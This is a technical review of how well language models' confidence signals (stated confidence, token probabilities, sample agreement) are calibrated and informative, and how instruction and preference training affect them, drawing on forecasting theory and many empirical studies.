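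This is called "calibeating" because the new forecasts beat the old Brier score by the old calibration error. More exactly, after t days the new score exceeds the score with perfect hindsight labels by at most K(ln t + 1)/t, where K is the number of distinct forecasts. With eleven forecast levels and 10,000 days, the excess is at most about 0.011. The guarantee holds even against the malicious rainmaker. The new forecasts may still be somewhat miscalibrated, but a randomised version of the procedure removes that error too.

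Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that forecasts calibrated under the Brier score are also calibrated under every other bounded proper score, a class that excludes the log score. But calibeating under the Brier score doesn't guarantee calibeating under the others. They construct two perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts, one of which is at least as good as the other under the Brier score but worse under a different bounded score. To fix this, they calibeat a finer sorting, which puts two days in separate groups if either forecaster gave them different probabilities.

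### Clustering near the base rate

These theorems limit what a calibration test can show, but they poorly describe how language models pass one. The ignorant forecaster has to learn the outcome of each forecast and adjust the next. A model answering benchmark questions usually answers each one separately, without learning whether its earlier answers were correct.

A model can pass a calibration test much more simply by keeping its confidence near the base rate. This takes no strategy, but the model must get the base rate from, for example, training or a researcher's later correction. And if it always gives about 60% confidence, it will look badly calibrated on a new set of questions where it gets only 30% right, whereas the strategic forecaster would adapt.

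Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found a case of such clustering. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, four instruction-tuned and one base. Each model answered 500 questions from each of six sets: well-known facts and obscure facts from PopQA, hard factual questions from SimpleQA, school arithmetic from GSM8K, and easier problems and harder problems from MATH.

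The researchers compared three signals of confidence. They asked the models to state their confidence, and sampled ten answers to each question to measure how much the answers agreed. They also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations, to predict from the question alone whether the samples would disagree. Before running the study, they set five hypotheses and a pass mark for each.

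The results did not support the hypothesis that agreement would be the best calibrated signal and stated confidence the worst. On all the test data, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for the probe and 0.043 for agreement, and these differences could be due to chance. A fairer comparison uses only the 842 test questions that had all three signals.

| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Share of base-rate uncertainty removed | Brier score |
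|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 16% | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 25% | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 31% | 0.147 |

The models answered 28% of these questions correctly, so someone who always said 28% would get a Brier score of 0.202. Stated confidence scores only slightly better. Agreement has twice the ECE of stated confidence, but also twice the resolution and the best Brier score. Choosing the signal with the lowest ECE would have meant choosing the least informative one. Small samples inflate resolution, but with 842 questions in ten bins the effect is at most about 0.003, too little to explain the gap. Agreement takes about ten times as much compute.

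### How far recalibration produced the result

The low ECE of stated confidence is largely due to recalibration. When Ghosh and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies. A model that gives 90% confidence on questions it gets right 28% of the time has an ECE of 0.62. The figures in the table come from another format, in which the models chose one of five verbal labels. The researchers converted the labels to probabilities and recalibrated them separately for each combination of model and question set. In nine of the ten combinations that supplied the 842 questions, the recalibrated confidence never exceeded 50%.

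The correction, not the models, put the confidences near the base rate, because the labels did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. If the labels had separated them well, the corrected values would have stayed far apart. Without correction, stated confidence can be both poorly calibrated and poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports ECEs from 0.16 to 0.27 for such confidence, and AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.60.

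The correction probably inflates the resolution as well. Recalibrating each combination separately gives low values to hard question sets and higher values to easy ones, whatever confidence the model stated, and these differences count as resolution when the data are pooled. Recalibration also raised the correlation between stated confidence and the probe from 0.09 to 0.83, and Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of that rise to differences in difficulty. Within a single question set, stated confidence may therefore be even less informative than 0.032 suggests. Recalibration may have inflated the figure for agreement too, so the two-to-one ratio is rough.

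Recalibration also explains a result that might seem to support the hedging hypothesis. With 50% as the dividing line, the researchers counted 90 questions with low stated confidence and high agreement, and only 9 with the reverse, because the recalibrated confidence could hardly ever count as high. Without the dividing line, the average difference between confidence and agreement was −0.006, so there was no general tendency to hedge or overclaim relative to agreement. The researchers also found no support for the hypothesis behind this count, that such mismatches result from features of the question.

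### Does the model have one confidence to report?

The models' expressed confidence also depended on how the researchers asked for it, a problem recalibration can't have caused. Besides the number and the five labels, the researchers offered the models a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If one underlying confidence drove all three responses, they should rank the questions similarly. The researchers set a rank correlation of 0.60 as the threshold, but found 0.13 between number and label, 0.25 between label and choice, and −0.07 between number and choice.

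Ties account for only part of this, because numbers bunched near the top leave little to rank. The models also passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more, even though the scoring made answering the better choice for anyone more than two-thirds sure.

On factual questions, the probe became informative about 7% of the way through the network's layers on average, compared with 28% on reasoning questions. This partly supported another of the hypotheses. But in 9 of 11 factual cases, a classifier given only the words of the question predicted disagreement about as well as the probe did at that depth, so the early signal may just reflect which kinds of question are hard.

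The researchers couldn't test their remaining hypothesis, about the difference between the 7B base model and its instruction-tuned version, because the base model used almost only two of the five labels, "certain" and "no idea", and their rules required at least three. The study therefore doesn't show that preference training, or any other part of post-training, made stated confidence uninformative. It also covers only one family of small, now old models, and the matched questions come from only 10 of the 30 combinations.

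Confidence scores computed from token probabilities can also have low ECE while barely separating true claims from false ones. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) calculated confidence in a claim by comparing the probability of its words when the prompt presents it as factual with their probability when the prompt presents it as non-factual. They tested the same true and false statements in eight languages. English had the highest ECE (0.158) but also the highest AUROC (0.778), while Hindi had the lowest ECE (0.060) and the lowest AUROC (0.581). Hindi's Brier score was 0.248, barely better than the 0.250 that would come from assigning 50% to every statement.

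### Few distinct values

A model's stated confidence also conveys less when it has only a few levels. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, gave nine models binary classification tasks from three benchmarks and counted the levels of confidence each model stated. Across 25 combinations of model and benchmark, the count ranged from 1 to 13. GPT-4o-mini used two levels on one benchmark, and GPT-5-nano used a single level on all three. An operator who wants to accept the most confident 70% of answers and send the rest to a person may have no threshold that does this, and rescaling the scores without changing their order can't create one.

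A model that uses only a few confidence levels can still convey a lot of information. Suppose its chance of being right varies evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. If it assigns 25% confidence to the lower half and 75% to the upper half, it keeps three-quarters of the available resolution. With five equal steps, it would keep 96%. Resolution falls more when the model uses the levels unevenly. With two levels, resolution is w(1 − w)d², where w is the share of answers at one level and d is the difference in accuracy between the levels. If d is 0.5, resolution is 0.0625 when each level gets half of the answers, but 0.012 when one level gets 95% of them.

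Sun and colleagues found that stated confidence ranks cases well despite being coarse. But they measured how well the model's answer and confidence together separate positive cases from negative ones, so accurate answers raise the score even if the confidence adds no information. GPT-5-nano scored 0.81 to 0.83 while using only one confidence level.

A model can become better calibrated while the confidence values it states stay within a narrow range. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that included a Brier penalty on its stated confidence. ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. They explain that the model only changed how often it used each of a few common values, which was enough to bring its average confidence closer to its average accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on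 a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

### Checking calibration within subgroups

Comparing benchmarks in this way exposes a forecaster whose confidence barely responds to the question. Dawid's more general test selects days by any rule that uses only information available beforehand, then checks whether the average forecast matches the frequency of rain on those days. Dawid proved that a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with one another expects to pass on every such set. Someone who always forecasts the frequency of rain so far will pass on the full record but, if wet weather tends to persist, will fail on the days that follow a rainy one. The rule can't depend on the outcome itself, because almost any forecaster would fail on a set made up only of dry days.

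For a language model, the sets can be topics or types of question. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) describes a model that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals. Such a model could still be perfectly calibrated overall. The constant forecaster from the previous section would be off by 30 points on both the easier and the harder questions.

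A model can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on some kinds of questions. In *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024), Mistral-7B's overall calibration looked acceptable, but its confidence about birth dates was far off for little-known people and for people of Asian nationalities. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports a multilingual model with an ECE of 0.045 on Portuguese requests overall and 0.312 on those about dates and times. Part of that difference arises because ECE is biased upward in small groups, so a subgroup check needs enough questions in each group.

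When calibration is checked within groups, the choice of groups matters as much as their size. Foster and Vohra's 2011 review considers weather that repeats the pattern dry, dry, wet, wet. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall, on odd days and on even days. The forecast fails on days that follow two dry days, because those days are always wet. To pass this check, a forecaster has to give rain a probability near 100% on those days, which increases resolution. Randomised strategies can pass many such checks at once, but only by learning the corresponding patterns from past data, which makes their forecasts informative. Dawid's *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985) proved that under a strict enough criterion of this kind, any two forecasters who pass must agree in the long run, given the same information.

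When calibration is checked over coarser groups of questions, a model's confidences can pass and still be uninformative within each group. Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated confidences separately for each question set, so the results should pass a check by set almost automatically. The recalibrated confidences could still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones within a set, and detecting that requires computing resolution or AUROC inside each set.

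## What does preference training do to a model's token probabilities?

Most before-and-after comparisons use token confidence, because base models produce it as readily as chat models do. They usually use multiple-choice questions and treat the probability of each letter (A, B, C or D) as the model's confidence in that option. Most find that chat models' probabilities are too extreme. Far fewer test whether the probabilities still distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

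### Early findings

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic's base models on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated when it saw lettered options before answering, but replacing the last option with "none of the above" made its calibration much worse.

Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick side experiment on models they had trained further with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. These models looked very poorly calibrated, but a single temperature adjustment, to 2.5, largely fixed this on three separate tests. A temperature of 2.5 divides the log-odds between two options, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 2.5, so 97% confidence becomes 80%. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that no temperature adjustment could fix. For the RLHF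 models, they reported only calibration curves, with no ECE or measure of ranking.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to compare GPT-4 before and after post-training. ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.074. OpenAI states that it tuned GPT-4 with RLHF but gives no details of the training method, so outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from preference training. The comparison also covers only calibration, and ECE can rise tenfold without any loss of information, as with the inflated version of the model in the earlier example.

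### How a reward changes the odds

The formula for the ideal trained model shows why overconfidence is likely. For a given prompt, preference training looks for the probabilities p(y) that maximise average reward minus the drift penalty:

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/p₀(y)).

Let p₁(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, as before. Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = β ln(p₁(y)/p₀(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting that into the objective turns it into

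β ln Z − β KL(p‖p₁).

The first term doesn't depend on p, and the KL divergence is zero only when p equals p₁, so p₁ is the optimum. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, Z cancels:

ln(p₁(A)/p₁(B)) = ln(p₀(A)/p₀(B)) + (r(A) − r(B))/β.

Training therefore adds the reward gap, divided by β, to the log-odds between the answers. Suppose the starting model gives A 60% and B 40%, or log-odds of 0.405. If A's reward is higher by 0.2 and β is 0.1, training adds 2, and the new log-odds of 2.405 correspond to about 92% for A. This reward gap is small, since under the Bradley–Terry model it means that 55% of raters prefer A. If 55% had preferred B instead, training would have lowered A's probability from 60% to 17%.

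Preference training changes a model's odds by an amount that depends on β, which developers choose to limit how far the model drifts from the original. A small β greatly magnifies the raters' preferences. A calibrated forecaster who learned the raters' verdict would also change their odds, but by an amount that depended on how often raters are right.

The effect on the ranking of answers by confidence depends on what determines the reward gap. Suppose the gap is always k times the model's original log-odds, perhaps because the answers raters find plausible are also the ones the base model gives high probability. Training then multiplies every log-odds by 1 + k/β. The model becomes more confident in every answer it favoured, but the order of those answers stays the same, and a temperature of 1 + k/β exactly reverses the change. The temperature of 2.5 that worked for Kadavath and colleagues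 would correspond to k = 1.5β.

Now suppose the gap follows something unrelated to the truth, such as the order of the options. Take a calibrated model answering questions with two options. On half of the questions it gives its favourite answer 70%, and on the other half 90%. Its favourite comes first half the time. If the reward model scores the first option higher by 0.0675, and β is again 0.1, training adds 0.675 to that option's log-odds. Fewer than 52% of raters need to prefer the first option to produce this gap. The model's confidence in its favourite becomes:

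| Original confidence, and how often the answer is right | Favourite comes first | Favourite comes second |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 82% | 54% |
| 90% | 95% | 82% |

The model still chooses the same answers, so its accuracy stays at 80%. But half of its answers now have 82% confidence, and this group mixes answers that are right 70% of the time with answers that are right 90% of the time. Resolution falls by half, from 0.010 to 0.005, and no rescaling can restore it. A larger gap would also change some of the model's choices and lower its accuracy. In written answers, a reward for length or tone could make confidence less informative in the same way.

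Restoring calibration by adjusting the temperature doesn't show which of these cases occurred, because it also worked for the confused model in the earlier example, which had lost most of its information. Kadavath and colleagues' results are what we would expect if RLHF had stretched all the log-odds evenly, but they don't establish that RLHF preserved the ranking.

A single temperature is not always enough. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reports that GPT-4's token probabilities remained less well calibrated than its stated confidence even after temperature scaling. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* that the shift after RLHF varies from case to case. They trained a correction that predicts a separate temperature for each token, and report calibration 10–50% better than with earlier corrections. Because this correction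 uses more than the confidence itself, it can also reorder answers by confidence, which a single temperature cannot do.

The formula is only a guide to real models, because training usually stops short of the optimum. Most preference data also consists of written replies rather than single answer letters, so applying the formula to multiple-choice tests assumes that what a model learns from comparing replies carries over to choosing between letters.

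### Preference collapse and its repair

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) make this assumption in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. They start from *preference collapse*, in which a trained model gives the preferred answer a larger share of the probability than the share of raters who preferred it, as in the earlier example with a β of 0.2. They propose that the same tendency makes models put nearly all their probability on one letter, whether or not it is the right one.

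They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions from MMLU, MedMCQA (medicine) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen letter divided by the total probability of all four letters. For one model, Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B, they plot the calibration error after pretraining, after supervised tuning and after DPO. Their tables start with the finished models, whose expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.142 to 0.201.

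That range isn't typical of preference-trained models, because Xiao and colleagues chose these four for their poor calibration. They left out the official Llama 3.1 8B model partly because its calibration was decent. One of the four, Vicuna-7B, may not have had preference training at all. Xiao and colleagues list it as an RLHF model, but their appendix describes it as Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 125,000 user-shared conversations.

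Their main repair was to train each model further on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, raising the probability of the correct letter. The loss was the log score of that letter. They compared this repair with temperature scaling:

| Model | ECE before repair | ECE with temperature scaling | ECE after fine-tuning | Accuracy before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62%, 64% |
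| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43%, 45% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62%, 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63%, 65% |

Fine-tuning reduced the error to between 2% and 7% without lowering accuracy. Its advantage over temperature scaling was less consistent on ARC-Challenge, a science test that the researchers kept out of the training data. There, fine-tuning did much better than temperature scaling for OLMo and Mistral, but slightly worse for the other two models.

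The repaired models also kept most of the benefits of preference training. GPT-4 rated their replies better than the original models' replies in 46% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model. So it seems that models can write replies people like without being overconfident about multiple-choice answers.

A second version of the repair also trained the models on the text of the questions and added a penalty for gaps between confidence and accuracy. It raised accuracy much further, to 83% for Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B, but left an ECE of 0.090. Xiao and colleagues explain this result with a threshold, the highest accuracy a model can reach with zero ECE. They argue that accuracy and calibration must conflict above this threshold. That is doubtful, because recalibration can remove calibration error without changing any answers.

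Xiao and colleagues report ECE and accuracy but not AUROC or resolution, so it is unclear whether the repaired confidences are better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model can have a low ECE even if it answers no better than chance. In one of their control experiments, training Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B on the calibration penalty alone reduced its ECE to 0.0002 and its accuracy to 25%, which is chance level. Training with calibration terms can even lower AUROC while improving ECE, as it did in some of Wang and colleagues' runs.

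### Instruction tuning and the chat template

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense separated the effect of tuning from the effect of the chat format. They tested six base models and their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU. They prompted each tuned model both with the same plain text as its base model and with its chat template, which adds markers that divide a conversation into turns.

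| Model | Base ECE | Tuned ECE, plain text | Tuned ECE, chat template | Accuracy, base and tuned (plain text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 63%, 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74%, 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 68%, 70% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81%, 82% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49%, 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73%, 74% |

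On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1. The chat template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 of ECE, so the template accounts for only a small part of the difference between base and chat models, and post-training as a whole accounts for the rest. The increase in ECE ranged from 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 32 for Gemma 3 4B, so the details of a developer's training may matter more than whether it includes a preference stage.

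The Brier scores in the same study offer a partial view of the information. Gemma 3 4B, tuned and tested with plain text, was right 57% of the time with an ECE of 0.384, so its average confidence was about 95%. A model that gave every one of those answers 95% would have a Brier score of 0.392. Gemma's was 0.381, hardly any better. The base version scored 0.197, compared with 0.250 for a constant forecast at its own accuracy. (The paper describes these scores as covering all four options, but at this accuracy a value of 0.381 is possible only for the chosen answer.)

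Anyone who took the tuned model's confidence at face value would therefore have learned almost nothing from its variation. But the information may still have been there. The difference between 99% and 99.99% barely affects a Brier score, though in log-odds it is about as large as the difference between 50% and 99%. If right and wrong answers differ in this way, adjusting the temperature can make the difference visible again. AUROC would have shown whether the information remained, but the study reports only accuracy, ECE and Brier scores for these models.

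The researchers then tested whether models are more confident in answers that appear to be their own. They showed each tuned model a question with a proposed answer, placed in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked whether the answer was correct. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to replying "true". They repeated this for all four options, so the assistant's turn often contained an answer the model would not have chosen.

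Confidence was on average 15.8 points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn than when it was in the user's, and expected calibration error (ECE) was 9.8 points higher. The gap in confidence was 19.5 points on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K and 9.4 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed a gap of 7.6 points on MMLU. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend moving a model's answer into the user's turn before asking about it, which reduces overconfidence without retraining.

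This bias would leave the ranking intact if it raised the log-odds of every answer equally. The researchers plotted confidence separately for correct and incorrect answers and generally saw no clear distinction. But the plots pool six models, which may hide a distinction within each model.

### Calibration over meanings

Single-letter answers are a narrow test of a model that normally writes sentences. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) instead measured confidence in the meaning of an answer. They sampled 50 replies to each question and grouped those that gave the same answer, using another language model where text matching wasn't enough. If 35 of the 50 replies named Paris in any wording, the model's confidence in Paris was 70%. They then compared the model's confidence in its most common answer with how often that answer was right.

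Across more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, nearly all base models were well calibrated in this sense when they answered directly. Small base models did about as well as large ones. Many instruction-tuned models were not well calibrated, and those models were usually overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the calibration of base models by the pretraining loss, which is the log score of each next token. Suppose a base model has 70% confidence on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could lower its loss by reducing the probability of every wording of its most probable answer on those questions. Pretraining should remove errors this easy to correct. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume, plausibly, that pretraining finds all the easy adjustments.

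The adjustments in their proof multiply each reply's probability by an exponential factor and then rescale, as preference training does with exp(r/β). But pretraining sets this factor to lower the log score, which penalises overconfidence, while preference training sets it to raise the reward, which may not. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF or DPO, although it doesn't rule it out. Supervised tuning still uses the log score, so it should harm calibration less.

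They tested this on three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised tuning, and one with supervised tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Comparing the last two versions isolates the effect of preference training. However, all three versions come from one base model, and the measure is again calibration error.

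The same theory predicts a calibration failure unrelated to preference training. A model can adjust its confidence in an answer only if it can predict, before writing, how likely it is to give that answer. It usually can't do this when it reasons through a hard mathematics problem. Base models that reasoned step by step were indeed poorly calibrated on mathematics, but they were underconfident rather than overconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of the 50 samples.

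*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares training methods in a more controlled way. It trains an instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B on identical data using either supervised tuning, reinforcement learning or DPO. Supervised tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while the other two made calibration worse.

Human taste can't explain the DPO result, because the experiment used no human raters. The preferred answer was always the training label. The rejected answer was a random wrong label in classification tasks and an empty reply in GSM8K and trivia questions. The cause may be how DPO treats one-sided preferences. It equates the reward gap with β times the change in log-odds, and β was 0.05 in this experiment. To match a preference that holds in 95% of comparisons, the log-odds would have to rise by ln(19)/0.05, or about 59. When the same answer wins every comparison, no finite increase is enough,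 so DPO keeps pushing the probabilities apart until training stops. A reward model biased towards confident wording could make overconfidence worse, but overconfidence can arise without one.

### Whether the ranking survives

None of these comparisons shows whether preference training alone lowers AUROC or resolution. Two other studies measured ranking before and after full post-training, and neither found a general decline.

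*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 at several sizes on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The post-trained versions had lower ECE and higher AUROC for both token confidence and stated confidence. This seems to contradict Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found that tuning raised the ECE of Qwen3 4B from 0.043 to 0.240.

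The two studies measured different things, however. Tao and colleagues asked models for some reasoning before the answer and took the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole response. That average depends largely on how predictable the wording is and only slightly on the probability of the final letter. The test also required a fixed format, which tuned models follow better than base models, so the gain in AUROC may come partly from better formatting. The gain is still evidence against the idea that post-training generally destroys the link between token confidence and correctness.

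*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) provides the most detailed figures. The researchers gave models ten facts about a respondent to a US Census Bureau survey, such as age and occupation, and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. These facts don't determine income, so a good forecaster should often give intermediate probabilities. The researchers calculated each probability from the model's probabilities for the two answer letters, averaging over both orders of the options. In the table, AUROC measures how well these probabilities rank high earners above low earners.

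| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | AUROC, base | AUROC, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Yi 34B | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

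Instruction tuning made calibration worse in six of the eight pairs, but AUROC was the same or higher in all of them. The clearest case is Llama 3 70B, which went from underconfident by 7 points on average to overconfident by 22, while its AUROC stayed at 0.86. Tuning changed the forecast probabilities much more than their order. Results on four other prediction tasks from the same survey were broadly similar, though less consistent.

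In this experiment, the base models' probabilities clustered around 50%, while the tuned models often gave probabilities near 0 or 1. To check whether these more extreme probabilities reflected the available evidence, Cruz and colleagues gave both versions of Mixtral 8x7B between two and ten facts about each person. Both became less confident when they had fewer facts, as they should. But even with very few facts, the tuned version's probabilities were much more spread out than the base version's.

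The ranking is unusually easy to preserve in this experiment. The question is the same for every person, so a reward for one of the two answers would shift all the log-odds by about the same amount and leave their order unchanged. Averaging over both orders of the options also removes most of the position effect that changed the ranking in the worked example above. On a test like MMLU, the possible answers change from one question to the next, and the reward gap between them could change too. A model's confidence could therefore become less informative across questions even though its ranking of people by income does not.

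## How informative is the confidence that trained models state?

Most chatbot users see a stated number or phrase if they ask for one, or a refusal to answer, but never the model's token probabilities. There is less evidence on how training changes these visible signals than on how it changes token confidence, because base models often don't give a readable confidence when asked. Most studies therefore describe finished models, and only a few compare the same model before and after tuning.

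### The 2023 findings

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues asked five RLHF-trained chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, for an answer and the probability that it was correct. They compared this stated confidence with the model's probability of giving that answer. Many of these models didn't reveal token probabilities, so the researchers drew ten samples per question and used the share that agreed with the most common answer. On TriviaQA, stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the sampled probability for all five models. For GPT-4, the ECE was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for the sampled probability.

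The result suggested that users could get around the damage RLHF does to token probabilities by asking the model how confident it is. It is weaker evidence about how informative that stated confidence is. The researchers also computed Brier scores after rescaling both stated confidence and the sampling estimate with a temperature, which removes much of the difference in calibration. Stated confidence then scored worse than sampling for four of the five models on TriviaQA, but better for four of the five on science questions (SciQ) and for all five on TruthfulQA. Sampling may have done better on TriviaQA partly because it uses the most common of ten answers, which can be more accurate than a single reply.

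One prompt change also improved calibration but made the stated confidence less informative. Asking GPT-4 for four guesses, each with a probability, reduced its ECE on SciQ from 0.201 to 0.056 but worsened its rescaled Brier score, which rose from 0.165 to 0.185.

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) was more pessimistic. It tested five models on eight sets of questions and found that most stated confidences were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Average ECE was 0.18 for GPT-4 and between 0.38 and 0.52 for the others. Average AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step through GSM8K's arithmetic problems, it gave 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was only 0.064 because it got 93.6% of the problems right, but its confidence had no resolution, since it was the same for right and wrong answers.

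The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Tian and colleagues showed that stated confidence was often better calibrated than sampled probabilities, but it could still be poorly calibrated. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.350 when the model gave a single guess.

The bunching at high round numbers need not come from preference training either. Xiong and colleagues suggest that models imitate how people talk about confidence, which they could learn from ordinary text. The stated confidence of Vicuna, which may have had no preference training, had an average ECE of 0.46 and an AUROC of 0.53. The models' stated confidence also left out information that could be recovered by sampling several answers. For GPT-3.5, measuring agreement among five sampled answers raised average AUROC from 0.56 to 0.73, in line with Ghosh and colleagues' later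 finding that agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence.

### The same answers in different prompts

Later work showed that neither stated confidence nor token confidence is always the better signal. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, which gave 20 settings. Each model gave a short answer and a probability. The researchers then kept the answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token confidence (the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities).

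| Signal | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Token confidence after the bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token confidence after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 | 0.308 |

Token confidence was worse than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones when measured after the bare question, but better when measured after the original prompt. Its AUROC was higher with the original prompt in all 20 settings, which rescaling alone can't explain.

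Average ECE did not reflect this change because the errors happened to be about the same size in both contexts. Token confidence averaged 15% after the bare question, where it was usually too low, and 73% after the original prompt, where it was always too high.

Most of the improvement came from telling the model to answer briefly. That instruction alone raised AUROC from 0.611 to 0.719 in one series of prompts, while asking for a probability made almost no difference. A likely reason is that chat models often respond to a bare question with a full sentence, so the probability of a two-word answer depends on the model's style as well as its knowledge.

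Comparisons of base and tuned models largely avoid this problem when they use multiple-choice questions instead of open answers. When Kim and Kang listed the options and asked for a letter, the average AUROC shift was only 0.043, and which signal was better never changed. Base models also reacted differently to the prompts, with AUROC rising in only 9 of 20 settings, although two of the five base models followed the requested format on fewer than one question in six. A single prompt can thus favour the tuned or the base model for reasons unrelated to either model's knowledge.

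The researchers also supplied answers and asked only for the probability that each was correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, a correct answer received just 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. On TriviaQA, writing a correct answer in its standard form instead of as the first accepted alias raised confidence by 0.114. This suggests that the stated confidences' AUROC of 0.702 comes mainly from separating easy questions from hard ones, and only slightly from separating right and wrong answers to the same question.

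*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports a related inconsistency. When the researchers asked models about each of four mutually exclusive options separately, the average confidences added up to between 135% and 315%, depending on the method and on whose answer the option appeared to be.

### When nearly every answer gets 95%

In small models, stated confidence may barely vary. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven models 524 trivia questions and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. On average, the models gave 91.7% of their answers a confidence of 95 or more, although most of the models were right only 59% to 76% of the time. Two models never gave a confidence below 50. AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683.

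Stated confidence can convey little when a model gives most of its answers the same level. As a rough example, suppose 92% of answers get the top confidence level, the other 8% share a lower one, and the low-confidence answers are right 40 percentage points less often. By the formula given earlier for two confidence levels, resolution is 0.92 × 0.08 × 0.4², or about 0.012. That is only about 5% of the base-rate uncertainty for a model that is right 65% of the time.

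Cacioli used one short prompt and always took each model's most probable reply, so other ways of asking might elicit more informative confidence. The study also can't show whether tuning caused the problem. Cacioli dropped a planned hypothesis about stated confidence after finding that the base version of Llama 3 8B didn't state any.

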